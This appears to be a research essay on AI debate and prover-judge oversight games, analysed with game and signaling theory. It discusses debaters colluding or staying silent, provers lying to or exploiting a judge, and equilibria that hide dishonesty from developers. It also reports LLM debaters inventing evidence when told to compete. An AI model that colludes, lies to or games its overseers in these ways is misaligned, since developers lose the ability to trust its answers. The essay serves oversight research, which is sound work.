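In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), Vojtěch Kovařík argued that debate works only if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. He warned against reasonable-sounding changes, such as penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive. In his example, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

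For example, let a win score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose pointing out a fatal flaw has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If confusion counts as a draw, pointing out the flaw raises the debater's expected score from 0 to 0.09. If confusion counts as a loss for both, the expected score falls to −0.01, so the debater keeps quiet. Kovařík argues more generally that when debaters can win or lose together, each has to weigh exposing the other's flaws against protecting their combined reward.

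Barnes raised the related worry that debaters would collude under Demski's scoring. Demski replied that this treats training too much like a negotiation between people. He argued that if training rewards each statement only for its immediate results, a debater in a prisoner's dilemma will learn to attack, because attacking earns more reward in every round. But this argument supports rewarding debaters over a short horizon rather than his scoring in particular.

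Opposed payoffs rule out deals in which both debaters gain, but the systems' own aims and beliefs may be less opposed than their rewards. In the comments on his post, Kovařík agreed that two opponents who disagree about the facts can still cooperate. If one thinks a piece of food is chocolate and the other thinks it is poison, both will be happy for the first to eat it. He expected this to be rare if the debaters are copies of the same model.

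Opposed payoffs don't make messages informative either. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves that competitive debate guarantees the judge no improvement over deciding alone, since it always has a babbling equilibrium. The proof assumes cheap talk, so it doesn't apply to debates that end in something the judge can check, such as the last pair of numbers in Demski's sum.

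Chen and colleagues also had pairs of language models look for errors in other models' answers. When told to compete, the debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a scale that gives most weight to catching every error. Only the version with instructions to collaborate beat the better single model on average.

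This is weak evidence against Kovařík, because the experiment changed the models' instructions and didn't train them on either set of payoffs. In the theory behind the collaborative version, debaters are rewarded for how much they reduce uncertainty about the right answer. A developer who can't tell which answers are right has no direct way to give that reward.

### Shah's objection and Demski's concession

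Shah objected to Demski that no scoring rule helps if debaters can always find another convincing lie, so that every argument, honest or not, has a rebuttal the judge would accept. The debaters and the judge then see the same pattern of statements and rebuttals whether the arguments are honest or not, and nothing in the game distinguishes the honest ones. For any honest strategy there should be an equivalent one that is sometimes dishonest, so honesty can't be the only equilibrium. Shah expected that either the second debater would concede after the first one's statement, or the two would rebut each other until one of them got the last word.

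If the honest side reaches an argument with no convincing rebuttal before time runs out, it gets the last word, and opposed payoffs are then enough to make honesty the only equilibrium. Shah added that Demski's scoring could make things worse in cases between these extremes, because a debater who has nothing to lose by exposing a lie under opposed payoffs may keep quiet under Demski's scoring for fear of the reply. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". For the debater to gain by exposing the lie under his scoring, the chance of a successful false reply has to be below 50%, even when a true refutation is certain to convince the judge.

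He then added a note to his post conceding that he had given little argument for his scoring. He had introduced the scoring to stop a losing debater from arguing forever. But a losing debater can argue forever only if convincing lies are always available, and in that case, as Shah had shown, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

Demski fell back on the claim that convincing lies might always exist but be harder to find in training than honest refutations. If debaters were already mostly honest, clumsy first attempts at lying would fail, so a debater would benefit from lying only if it learned the whole skill in a single training step. He admitted that it would be hard to be confident in the assumptions behind this argument. And if lies are that hard to find, a losing debater can't keep producing them even without the special scoring, so the scoring adds little.

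### Why transcripts may not settle it

Under Demski's scoring, a debater in the honest equilibrium concedes as soon as the rules allow, because the opponent has told the truth and there is nothing to refute. In the silent equilibrium, a debater concedes just as early to avoid being refuted. Both equilibria produce the same transcript, an answer followed by a concession, so a developer could not tell from even thousands of transcripts whether the answers were true.

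Comparing the answers with known facts would help where those facts are available, but debate is meant for questions where they aren't. A developer could also plant a false opening statement and see whether the other debater challenges it. Failure to challenge it would be a warning sign, though the debater might just be bad at finding errors. As Demski noted, early concessions leave little training data from the later stages of debate, where a debater would learn to refute false objections.

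## Which equilibria can signaling theory rule out?

Signaling theory can rule out an equilibrium that depends on the judge responding implausibly to a message that nobody sends. Nash equilibrium allows any response to such a message, because a bad response to a message that never arrives doesn't lower the judge's payoff. Refinements of Nash equilibrium restrict these responses and rule out equilibria that violate the restrictions. In the proof game, they rule out the equilibrium without proofs if most of the prover's answers are wrong, but not if most are right.

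### The proof game when most answers are wrong

Suppose the prover's answers are right only 40% of the time, instead of 60% as before. A judge with no other information should reject every answer, and will be correct 60% of the time.

| | Judge accepts only answers with proofs | Judge rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Prover attaches a proof to every right answer** | Judge correct 100%, prover accepted 40% | Judge correct 60%, prover accepted 0% |
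| **Prover never attaches a proof** | Judge correct 60%, prover accepted 0% | Judge correct 60%, prover accepted 0% |

The top left cell is the separating equilibrium again, and the bottom right cell is also an equilibrium. There, the judge would reject the answer even with a proof, so the prover gains nothing by attaching one. Because no proofs arrive, this policy does not hurt the judge.

But the policy makes little sense, because only right answers have proofs, so a judge who did receive one should accept the answer. If the prover can count on that, it will attach a proof to every right answer, and the equilibrium no longer holds. An answer without a proof is then right at most 40% of the time, so the judge will always reject it, and only the separating outcome is left.

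The same requirement has no effect when 60% of answers are right, because the judge already accepts answers without proofs. Training usually makes a prover more accurate. If the prover and judge haven't settled on using proofs by the time accuracy passes 50%, they can settle on doing without them, and no refinement of this kind rules that out.

This is partly because the verdict is yes or no. Suppose the judge instead reports the probability that the answer is right, and the prover's reward equals that probability. Without proofs, the judge reports 0.6. A proof would raise this to 1, so a prover with a right answer would attach one. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) describes the general version of this argument. Suppose each sender wants a high estimate and can prove that its case is at least as good as it really is. The sender with the best case does so. The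 sender with the next-best case then does the same to avoid being grouped with worse cases, and so on until every sender has revealed the truth.

All this assumes that the judge notices any proof the prover attaches. Wolitzky describes a 2021 model by Denti in which observing the sender's signal takes the receiver some effort. If looking for a proof takes the judge even a little effort, the no-proof equilibrium returns at 40%. The judge expects no proofs and so doesn't look, which leaves the prover no reason to attach one.

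### The intuitive criterion

An unexpected proof can only have come from a prover with a right answer. Most unexpected messages could have come from several types of sender, where a sender's type is whatever it privately knows. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a way to narrow these down in 1987, which they called the intuitive criterion. It has four steps:

1. Take an equilibrium and write down what each type of sender gets in it.
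2. Pick a message that no type sends. For each type, find the most it could get by sending that message, if the receiver responds sensibly to some belief about who sent it.
3. Eliminate every type whose best possible result is worse than what it already gets.
4. Assume the receiver believes that the message came from one of the remaining types. If some type would now gain by sending it, even under the receiver's least favourable sensible response, the equilibrium fails.

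In Cho and Kreps's example, a sender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The sender orders beer or quiche for breakfast, and a receiver who sees the order decides whether to start a fight. The receiver wants to fight only a weak sender. Strong senders prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. Getting the preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the sender, and avoiding a fight is worth 2.

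In one equilibrium, both types order quiche, and the receiver would fight anyone who ordered beer. The weak sender gets 3 and the strong sender gets 2. A weak sender could get at most 2 from ordering beer, so the criterion rules out the weak type as the one who orders it. A strong sender could get 3. The receiver should therefore conclude that anyone who orders beer is strong and not fight them. The strong sender would then switch to beer, so the equilibrium fails.

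The game also has an equilibrium in which both types order beer, and this one passes the test. Only a weak sender could gain from switching to quiche, so the receiver would fight anyone who ordered it, and the weak sender therefore stays with beer.

Cho and Kreps justified the criterion by imagining that the sender makes a speech with the unexpected order: "I am having beer, and you should believe I am strong, because a weak person would have no reason to do this." The Stiglitz critique, as Wolitzky calls it, is that if senders can make such speeches, the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them belong in the game. If strong senders are expected to switch to beer, for example, the receiver should fight anyone who still orders quiche. A weak sender then gets only 1 from quiche and would rather have beer too, so the speech is no longer convincing.

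The criterion is also fairly weak, because it eliminates a type only if that type couldn't possibly gain. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) gives an example, recast here as a job application. Good and poor candidates, in equal numbers, can apply or stay out. Staying out is worth 0 to everyone. A good candidate who applies gets 2 if the employer accepts and −2 if the employer refuses, while a poor one gets 1 or −3. The employer wants to accept if an applicant has more than a one-in-three chance of being good.

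In one equilibrium nobody applies, because the employer would assume any applicant is a poor candidate and reject them. Both types would gain if the employer accepted, so the intuitive criterion eliminates neither type and the equilibrium survives. But a good candidate always gets 1 more from applying than a poor one. A good candidate will apply if the chance of acceptance is above a half, whereas a poor candidate needs at least three quarters. A stricter test called D1, from work by Banks and Sobel in the same year, uses this difference. Under D1, if every response that would tempt one type to apply would tempt another type more, the receiver should rule out the first type. The employer must then believe that applicants are good, so the equilibrium fails.

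### Refinements for cheap talk

Neither test can rule out any equilibrium outcome in cheap talk. Every type can send every message at no cost, so senders who use all the messages can produce any equilibrium outcome. The judge then has no unexpected messages to interpret.

Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) avoids this by assuming that the players already share a language. There is always some unused message whose literal meaning the receiver understands but may not believe. Farrell called such a message a neologism. Its literal meaning is that the sender belongs to some group of types. It is credible if the types in that group, and no others, would do better than in the equilibrium if the receiver believed it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

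Suppose Sally knows her own ability and Rayco must decide whether to offer her a demanding or an undemanding job. In a babbling equilibrium, Rayco ignores what she says and always offers the undemanding job. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she can break this equilibrium by saying "my ability is high". The claim is credible because she gains from being believed only if it is true. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she would make the claim either way, so it isn't credible and doesn't rule out the equilibrium. The same is true of a prover who says "my answer is right", because it wants the verifier to accept its answer whether or not it is right.

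People seem to reason somewhat like this. In *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, Lai and Lim (2018) found that laboratory subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. The credibility of the available neologism also predicted how senders abandoned an equilibrium.

Farrell's test can reject every equilibrium without identifying a replacement. In the Crawford-Sobel example with a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals, and the judge's highest estimate is 0.733. Suppose the sender says "θ is above 0.756". A judge who believed this would estimate 0.878. A sender with θ of exactly 0.756 wants an estimate of 0.806, which is equally far from 0.733 and 0.878, so senders with a higher θ gain from making the claim and senders with a lower θ lose. The claim is therefore credible, and the equilibrium fails the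 test. The other two equilibria, with one and two intervals, fail in the same way because the sender can credibly claim that θ is above 0.6 in the first and above 0.733 in the second.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a condition called "no incentive to separate", which some equilibrium always meets, at least in models like Crawford and Sobel's. The sender with the lowest θ must be at least as happy with the equilibrium as it would be if the judge knew its θ. In the example, a sender with θ of 0 wants an estimate of 0.05. If the judge knew θ, it would estimate 0, which is off by 0.05. Babbling gives an estimate of 0.5 and the two-interval equilibrium gives 0.2, so both are further off and fail the condition. The three-interval equilibrium passes because its estimate of 0.067 is off by only 0.017.

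The lowest sender matters because, if it could prove its θ, it would do so in any equilibrium that fails the condition. The judge has little reason to doubt a sender that claims the lowest θ, since senders in this model generally want to seem higher than they are. Chen, Kartik and Sobel also show that the condition holds in the limit if there is some chance that the sender is always honest and some chance that the judge takes messages literally, and both chances shrink to zero. The same is true if there is a penalty for lying that shrinks to zero. However, both results cover only equilibria in which a higher θ never leads to a lower message. Without that restriction, in a version with finitely many types and messages, adding the honest and literal-minded players does not rule out any equilibria.

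The condition rules out no equilibria when the prover always wants acceptance. The worst outcome for a prover with a wrong answer is that the judge knows it's wrong, so every equilibrium satisfies the condition. In pure cheap talk, every equilibrium of such a game is uninformative anyway, so the condition has no informative one to select. A developer who wants an informative equilibrium would have to change the game.

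### When lying has a cost

Penalties for lying are one such change. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), the sender incurs a penalty that grows at an increasing rate as its claim moves away from the truth. This penalty could reflect random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying.

Kartik finds that nearly every sender still exaggerates. The judge expects this and corrects for it, so the exaggeration doesn't fool the judge on average, but senders keep exaggerating because the judge would mark down an honest claim too. Senders with a low θ all make different claims, so the judge can infer θ from the claim. Those with θ near the top run out of room to exaggerate, so they share the highest claims, however large the penalty for lying. As the penalty grows, the equilibria approach truthful reporting. As it shrinks towards zero, more senders share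 claims and the claims become greatly inflated. These results apply to one class of equilibria, which Kartik selects with a further refinement.

If a prover can fake a proof in the proof game, the outcome depends on how much faking lowers its payoff. Suppose 40% of answers are right, acceptance is worth 1 to the prover, and the judge can't tell a fake from a real proof. If faking lowers the prover's payoff by more than 1, nobody fakes and the game is unchanged. If faking lowers it by only 0.3, a prover with a wrong answer could gain 0.7 from a successful fake. The intuitive criterion then can't rule out that a proof came from such a prover, so the judge may keep treating every proof as a fake and rejecting every answer.

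D1 does remove this equilibrium. Real proofs take no effort, so a prover with a right answer will send one for any chance of acceptance, while a faker needs a chance of at least 30%. But the equilibrium that replaces it is no better for the judge. Every right answer comes with a proof, two thirds of the wrong answers come with a fake one, and the judge accepts 30% of proofs. Half of the proofs are real, so the judge is correct on half of the 80% of cases with a proof and on all of the 20% without one. Its overall accuracy is 60%, the same as if it rejected everything. Making fakes easier to produce changes how often the judge accepts but not how often it is correct.

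### Can learning justify these tests?

The Stiglitz critique loses its force if senders actually send the unexpected messages while they are learning, because receivers can then see who sends them. Fudenberg and He show how this works in the job application game.

Suppose each candidate initially believes that the employer accepts about 48% of applications, and the employer initially believes that only a quarter of applicants are good. A candidate who cares only about the current round expects a small loss from applying and so doesn't apply. Candidates then never learn whether they were wrong, so the equilibrium with no applications lasts forever.

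Now suppose candidates value a payoff in the next round at least 92% as much as the same payoff today. A good candidate then applies despite the expected loss, because if the employer turns out to accept applicants, the candidate can profit in every later round. It keeps applying through a series of refusals and never gives up before a poor candidate does, since applying is always worth more to a good candidate. The employer gradually learns that good candidates apply at least as often as poor ones and begins to accept applicants.

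Fudenberg and He prove a general version for large populations that meet at random. If senders are patient and everyone lives long enough to learn, an unexpected signal can't make the receiver shift its odds towards the type that finds the signal less attractive. The rule applies only if the other type could gain from the signal, since otherwise that type may hardly ever try it. The proof game meets this condition when 40% of answers are right, which gives a prover with a right answer a reason to experiment with proofs, but not when 60% are right. A companion paper, *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017), derives a related refinement for players who also know each other's payoffs.

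*Justified Communication Equilibrium* (Clark and Fudenberg, 2021) adds speech to the model. Senders can accompany a signal with a claim about their type, and receivers are "initially trusting", meaning they act on such a claim until they personally catch someone lying with it. Senders also play far more often than receivers, as a large firm hires far more often than a worker changes jobs. Most receivers therefore meet only experienced senders who have stopped experimenting.

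A type is justified in sending an unexpected signal if some sensible response would make that type willing to send it without making any other type strictly prefer to send it. In a justified communication equilibrium, each signal has at least one accompanying message that leads the receiver to respond as if the sender were a justified type. Clark and Fudenberg prove that every stable outcome of their learning process is a justified communication equilibrium, and that all such equilibria pass a version of the intuitive criterion.

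The result depends on receivers initially trusting what senders say. In one example, one type of sender would gain by entering a market if the receiver recognized its type, while the other type is always worse off entering. If receivers start out assuming that any entrant is the second type, whatever it says, both types can stay out permanently. Few senders enter, so few receivers learn that their assumption is wrong, and senders learn not to enter. The refinement also rules out no equilibria when the sender's only actions are cheap talk.

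### How far this carries over to AI training

Several of these assumptions fit AI training badly. A prover trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tries only what its own randomness produces, rather than experimenting to find out how the judge responds, and training reinforces whatever earns reward. Proofs produced by chance could still teach the judge to accept them, but if only one in ten thousand answers contains such a proof, the judge has little to learn from. Fudenberg and He also assume that the receiver learns the truth after every match, and note that a great many outcomes can persist otherwise. Developers can tell the judge the truth for math problems with known answers, but not for the questions that oversight games are ultimately meant for.

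Both learning models describe steady states, in which each player is right to treat the others' behaviour as fixed. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating it as fixed is correct when the other players are frozen but not when all of them are training at once. Clark and Fudenberg's result also depends on senders having much more experience than receivers. They could derive no interesting restrictions for the case where both sides play equally often, as a prover and judge usually do in joint training.

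The intuitive criterion assumes that a judge who receives an unexpected message works out which senders could gain from sending it. A trained network's response to such a message depends instead on how the network generalizes from its training data. A refinement like the intuitive criterion therefore predicts the outcome of training only where the network happens to respond as the judge in the theory would.

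A language-model judge may fairly often respond to proofs the way signaling theory assumes. It has seen many careful proofs attached to right answers, so it may well accept the first valid proof a prover sends, much like Clark and Fudenberg's trusting receivers. The same tendency could make it accept a fluent but invalid proof. If wrong answers earlier in training tended to come with long technical arguments, the judge might instead treat a valid proof as evidence that the answer is wrong. The equilibrium in which it rejects everything could then persist at 40%, even though requiring a sensible response to proofs rules that equilibrium out.

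An equilibrium that passes every test can also collapse. Suppose the prover has only cheap talk and 40% of its answers are right. The judge does best by rejecting everything, which makes it right 60% of the time. But if the judge is a neural network and some odd phrase happens to make it accept, a prover that finds the phrase by chance will use it for every answer. The judge's accuracy will then fall to 40% until it learns to ignore the phrase. Economists' models leave this out because they assume the judge already knows that the phrase means nothing.

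A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could go through Cho and Kreps's four steps, though training would still determine whether it did so and whether its verdict followed from them. Developers can test how the judge responds to messages that the prover never sends by freezing a copy of the judge and showing it examples, such as valid proofs and plausible fakes. If 40% of answers are right and the judge accepts valid proofs, the no-proof equilibrium will last only until the prover tries a valid proof. If 60% are right, the judge's acceptance of valid proofs is no evidence against that equilibrium.

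## Will AI systems and their judge settle on the truth because it stands out?

AI systems and their judge could settle on the truth if it stands out to all of them and none of them gains by departing from it. On a hard question, though, a common misconception or an easy default answer may stand out more. A prover that is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer can also gain by calling a wrong answer right.

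### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considered people who have to match each other's choices without conferring. He asked his students where and when they would go if they had to meet a stranger in New York the next day with no way to arrange it beforehand. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. Any other place and time would also be an equilibrium if both people chose it, and would work just as well. Schelling called an answer that stands out in this way a focal point.

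The truth could be a focal point for AI systems. Suppose two copies of a model have to answer 17 × 23 without conferring, and both score 1 if their answers match. Each can work out that the answer is 391. To match on a wrong answer, both would have to pick the same one out of countless wrong numbers.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the truth can't stand out as the single alternative to many possible lies. Two systems that both swapped "yes" and "no" would match as often as two honest ones. For these questions, the argument relies on ordinary language. A language model has already learned from human text what "yes" means, so it and the judge start with the honest code and would somehow have to switch to the reversed one. Networks trained from scratch have no such language to start from.

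Focal points can work even when players want somewhat different things. Schelling tried a version of heads or tails in which two players won only if they matched. One got the larger prize if both chose heads, and the other got it if both chose tails. Of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads, 16 chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain less. Those 15 settled for the chance of a smaller prize because they would win nothing from a mismatch. A prover with a wrong answer has no such reason to tell the truth, since the truth gets its answer rejected, which is already its worst outcome.

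### A slight preference for honesty

Perhaps a small dislike of lying would be enough to tip the players towards a good equilibrium. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, tested this idea on a game that Robert Aumann had used in 1990 to show how little a promise can be worth. Alice and Bob each choose c or d, with these payoffs (Alice's first):

| | Bob plays c | Bob plays d |
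|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays c** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Alice plays d** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Alice and Bob both playing c is an equilibrium, and so is both playing d, which gives them lower payoffs but is safer. Suppose Bob promises beforehand to play c. Aumann pointed out that Bob wants Alice to play c whatever he plans to do, because her doing so raises his payoff from 0 to 9 if he plays c and from 7 to 8 if he plays d. He would make the promise either way, so Alice learns nothing from it.

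Demichelis and Weibull added a preference for honesty that only breaks ties, so players tell the truth unless lying would give them a higher payoff. They assumed a language with a message for each action and one for making no promise. They modeled a large population playing the game repeatedly, with strategies that earn higher payoffs spreading.

Suppose everyone in this population plays d. Nobody says "I will play c", because saying "I will play d" is honest and earns them as much. A small group can therefore use "I will play c" to recognize each other. Its members say it, play c with anyone else who says it, and play d with everyone else. They earn 9 with each other and at least 7 with outsiders, so the group grows. Demichelis and Weibull call this a "secret handshake", a term from earlier work. They prove that in symmetric coordination games with a single best equilibrium, only the best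 outcome is stable in the long run.

Players can reach the best outcome while lying. In another of Demichelis and Weibull's equilibria, everyone says "I will play d" and then plays c, but plays d against anyone who says something else. A player who switched to the honest message would get a lower payoff, so the weak preference for honesty doesn't break the equilibrium. They compare the players to two friends who jokingly agree to meet at the bad restaurant when both know they are going to the good one.

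When only one player can talk, their model roughly selects the equilibrium that the talker prefers. In the proof game where 60% of answers are right, that would be the pooling equilibrium, in which the judge accepts everything. The result may not carry over to the proof game, because messages in their model are about what a player plans to do, while a prover's messages are about what it knows. But the result gives no reason to expect a slight preference for honesty to favour the judge.

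Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, a comment on their paper, also raises a technical problem, which is that the result depends on the assumption that honesty only breaks ties. In Heller's example, two players get 3 each if both choose a, 2 if both choose b, 1 if both choose c, and nothing otherwise. They first send each other one of four messages, chosen at random. If the messages are the same, they play c, and if not, they play b. This earns them 1.75 on average, well short of 3. But every message is already in use, so none is free for a handshake. And if some players start to favour one message, they send matching messages more often and so get the payoff of 1 more often, which pushes them back towards choosing at random.

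A tie-breaking preference for honesty destroys this pattern, because players drop any message that makes them lie when another gives the same payoff. If lying instead carries a small penalty that is subtracted from the payoff, players send the more heavily penalized messages only a little less often. Those messages then coincide less often, which makes up for the penalty, so the inefficient pattern survives. Heller adds that a tie-breaking dislike of hard-to-pronounce words would have selected the best outcome just as well as honesty did. A language model's inclination to be honest is probably closer to Heller's small penalty, since training can trade a little honesty for a little more reward.

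### Reasoning a few steps from the truth

Vincent Crawford took another approach in 2003, in a model of players who lie about their intentions. Some of his players don't work out an equilibrium at all. They start from the literal truth and reason a few steps from there. The same steps are easy to follow in the proof game if no proofs are available:

1. An honest prover says whether its answer is right.
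2. A trusting judge believes it.
3. A prover that expects a trusting judge says that every answer is right.
4. A judge that expects this ignores the claim.

The truth lasts here only if the players stop at the second step. If the prover and the judge wanted the same verdict, the prover would gain nothing by moving to the third step, and they would stay with the truth however far they reasoned. If the prover wanted the judge to be wrong, their strategies would cycle. The prover would lie to a trusting judge, the judge would learn to believe the opposite, and the prover would then mislead it by telling the truth. Crawford used a mix of shallow and deep reasoners to explain how lies can succeed in games of pure conflict, where nobody should believe any message in equilibrium.

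People do often stop early. In 2006 Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang reported laboratory experiments on a version of Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be higher than the truth warrants. Senders revealed more than they would in even the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied more on what they heard. Less information got through, however, as the two sides' interests moved apart.

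One explanation is that many people dislike lying. Demichelis and Weibull cite a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, which found that people on average prefer not to tell a lie that gains them little and costs the other person a lot. A follow-up by Hurkens and Kartik found that Gneezy's data also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the others lie whenever they gain from it. Rewards can also make people less truthful. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes an experiment in which people reported truthfully more often for a flat fee than under a payment scheme designed to make truth an equilibrium.

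A language model may begin training with some of these human habits because it learned from human writing. But people in a laboratory play a few dozen rounds, while reinforcement learning may run for many more. A prover that gets more reward by claiming every answer is right will tend to move to the third step.

### When another answer stands out more

Even players rewarded only for matching may do better with something other than the truth. Suppose two copies of a model each solve a hard problem correctly 70% of the time, independently, and never make the same mistake. If both answer honestly, they match 49% of the time. If both always answer "1", they match every time. Both policies are equilibria, since a copy can do no better than give its best answer when its partner is honest, or "1" when its partner always answers "1". The two policies do about equally well on an easy problem like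 17 × 23, but honest copies match less often as problems get harder.

A popular false belief can beat the truth when too few of the other players know better. Suppose a model scores by matching the answer of a random partner. It may know that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but if it expects 60% of its partners to say Sydney and the rest to say Canberra, it will score better by saying Sydney. The danger is smaller between copies of one model, which know the same things, than between a strong model and a weaker one or a human judge.

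When the judge can't check the debaters' answers, the answer it already expects wins. Suppose a judge thinks answer A is 70% likely to be right, and neither debater can say anything that would change its mind. A debater who scores by convincing the judge should then argue for A, even if it knows that B is true. Truth that stands out to both debaters doesn't help unless it also stands out to the judge.

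*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the general point that two players may have no focal point in common if a different equilibrium stands out to each. In an oversight game, the judge is likely to be the one to whom a different equilibrium stands out, because two debaters built from the same model will usually notice the same things, and a human or a smaller model may not.

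### What language models choose when they have to match

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well language models coordinate without communicating. They put 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a positive number", to 16 models and 301 people. One group of people just had to give a valid answer, another had to match a random partner, and a third had to differ from one. The models did all three tasks, answering each question 50 times in each. The figures below show how often two answers agreed:

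| | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any valid answer** | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| **Match your partner** | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| **Differ from your partner** | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models changed their answers when they had to match, rather than just repeating their usual ones. They gave "1" 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match. But three of the 16 models matched themselves slightly less often when told to try.

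None of these questions has a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether models would choose a salient answer over a true one. It does show that models can find a shared default like "1" without communicating or training on the game. It also shows that agreement between copies is weak evidence of truth, since they agreed more than half the time even though there was no correct answer and no reward for agreeing.

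Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models coordination questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where players choose from a list. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but in the main comparison people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where cultural associations mattered more. The models tended to choose options that were central in some way. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long analysis and then picked the first option on the list, though the order was random. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above, so they had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it unprompted.

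### Does consistency recover the truth?

Some methods try to get true answers from a model by looking for answers that fit together, without using any answers already known to be correct. Many sets of answers fit together, so these methods face the same selection problem, even though they aren't games between separate players.

The method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) shows a model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and records the model's internal activity each time. It then searches that activity for a signal that gives the two versions confident probabilities adding up to 1, as the truth would. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can also pass this test. For example, if the prompt mentions a character's opinion, a signal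 for "the character agrees" scores perfectly by giving one version a probability of 1 and the other 0. In their experiments, such methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by labelling a whole set of examples together. Their algorithm looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Much like pooling, giving every example the same label would score well, so they added simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be true.

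Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for grade-school math and for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The method therefore didn't settle on popular misconceptions there, at least with a 70-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse than it would have with correct labels. The method also did well on a task where the model could outperform people. It identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for human annotators.

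The method failed when the intended answer didn't stand out. Wen and colleagues paired poems so that the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing pointed the model to that rule, and the method did no better than chance. The search worked well when it started from about eight random labels, but it often got stuck in a poor solution when every example started with a random label or with the model's own first guess.

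*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate, Wen and colleagues' method and several others all optimise, at least approximately, the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers taken together. This improves accuracy when the model's initial probabilities are a good approximation to the real data. The methods then settle on the truth because the model already rated it most likely, and they would settle on a misconception if the model had rated that most likely instead.

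Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether unsupervised methods pick out truth when other features compete with it. They took math problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, presumably because these features were less salient to the model. On statements by politicians and others, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

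These tests used an 8-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, and the truth might stand out more to a stronger model. They also replaced Wen and colleagues' algorithm with one that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. But the rival features resemble ones a debate judge would see. A note that someone agrees with an answer is a cue about what a listener wants to hear, and training against a judge who responds to such cues would teach debaters to supply them.

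Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels. Their design suggests a partial check, in which a developer attaches a cue to randomly chosen answers and sees whether the verdicts shift towards it. Because the cue is random, any such shift is an error, and the developer can detect it without knowing the correct answers. The check only works for cues that someone has thought to try.

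## Which equilibrium do learning processes reach in signaling games?

If sender and receiver share a goal, simple learning processes usually reach an informative equilibrium, though often not the best one. If the sender only wants acceptance, as in the proof game, the outcome depends on where learning starts, how much each side experiments, and which side adapts faster.

### Learning a code from nothing

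The philosopher David Lewis introduced the simplest signaling game in 1969. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one right act, and both players score 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. The signals mean nothing at first. With two states and two signals, the game has two perfect codes, because either signal can stand for either state. It also has babbling equilibria.

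One way to model learning in this game is with urns:

1. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act.
2. Chance picks a state. The sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the signal written on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball from that signal's urn and performs the act written on it.
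4. Both put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

Players can learn to signal knowing only whether they have just succeeded, even if they don't know that they are in a game. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved this for two equally likely states in *Learning to signal* (2009). With probability 1, the success rate approaches 100%, and the two possible codes are equally likely to emerge.

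Babbling doesn't last in this game because chance correlations between signals and states grow. Suppose the sender happens to have sent signal A slightly more often in state 1 than in state 2. The receiver then succeeds more often when it treats A as a sign of state 1, so it adds more balls for that reading. As a result, the sender succeeds more often when it sends A in state 1. Argiento and colleagues show that any such correlation, however small, tends to increase.

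A smoother model of learning is the replicator equation, which biologists and economists use for populations. The share of players using a strategy changes at this rate:

share × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff)

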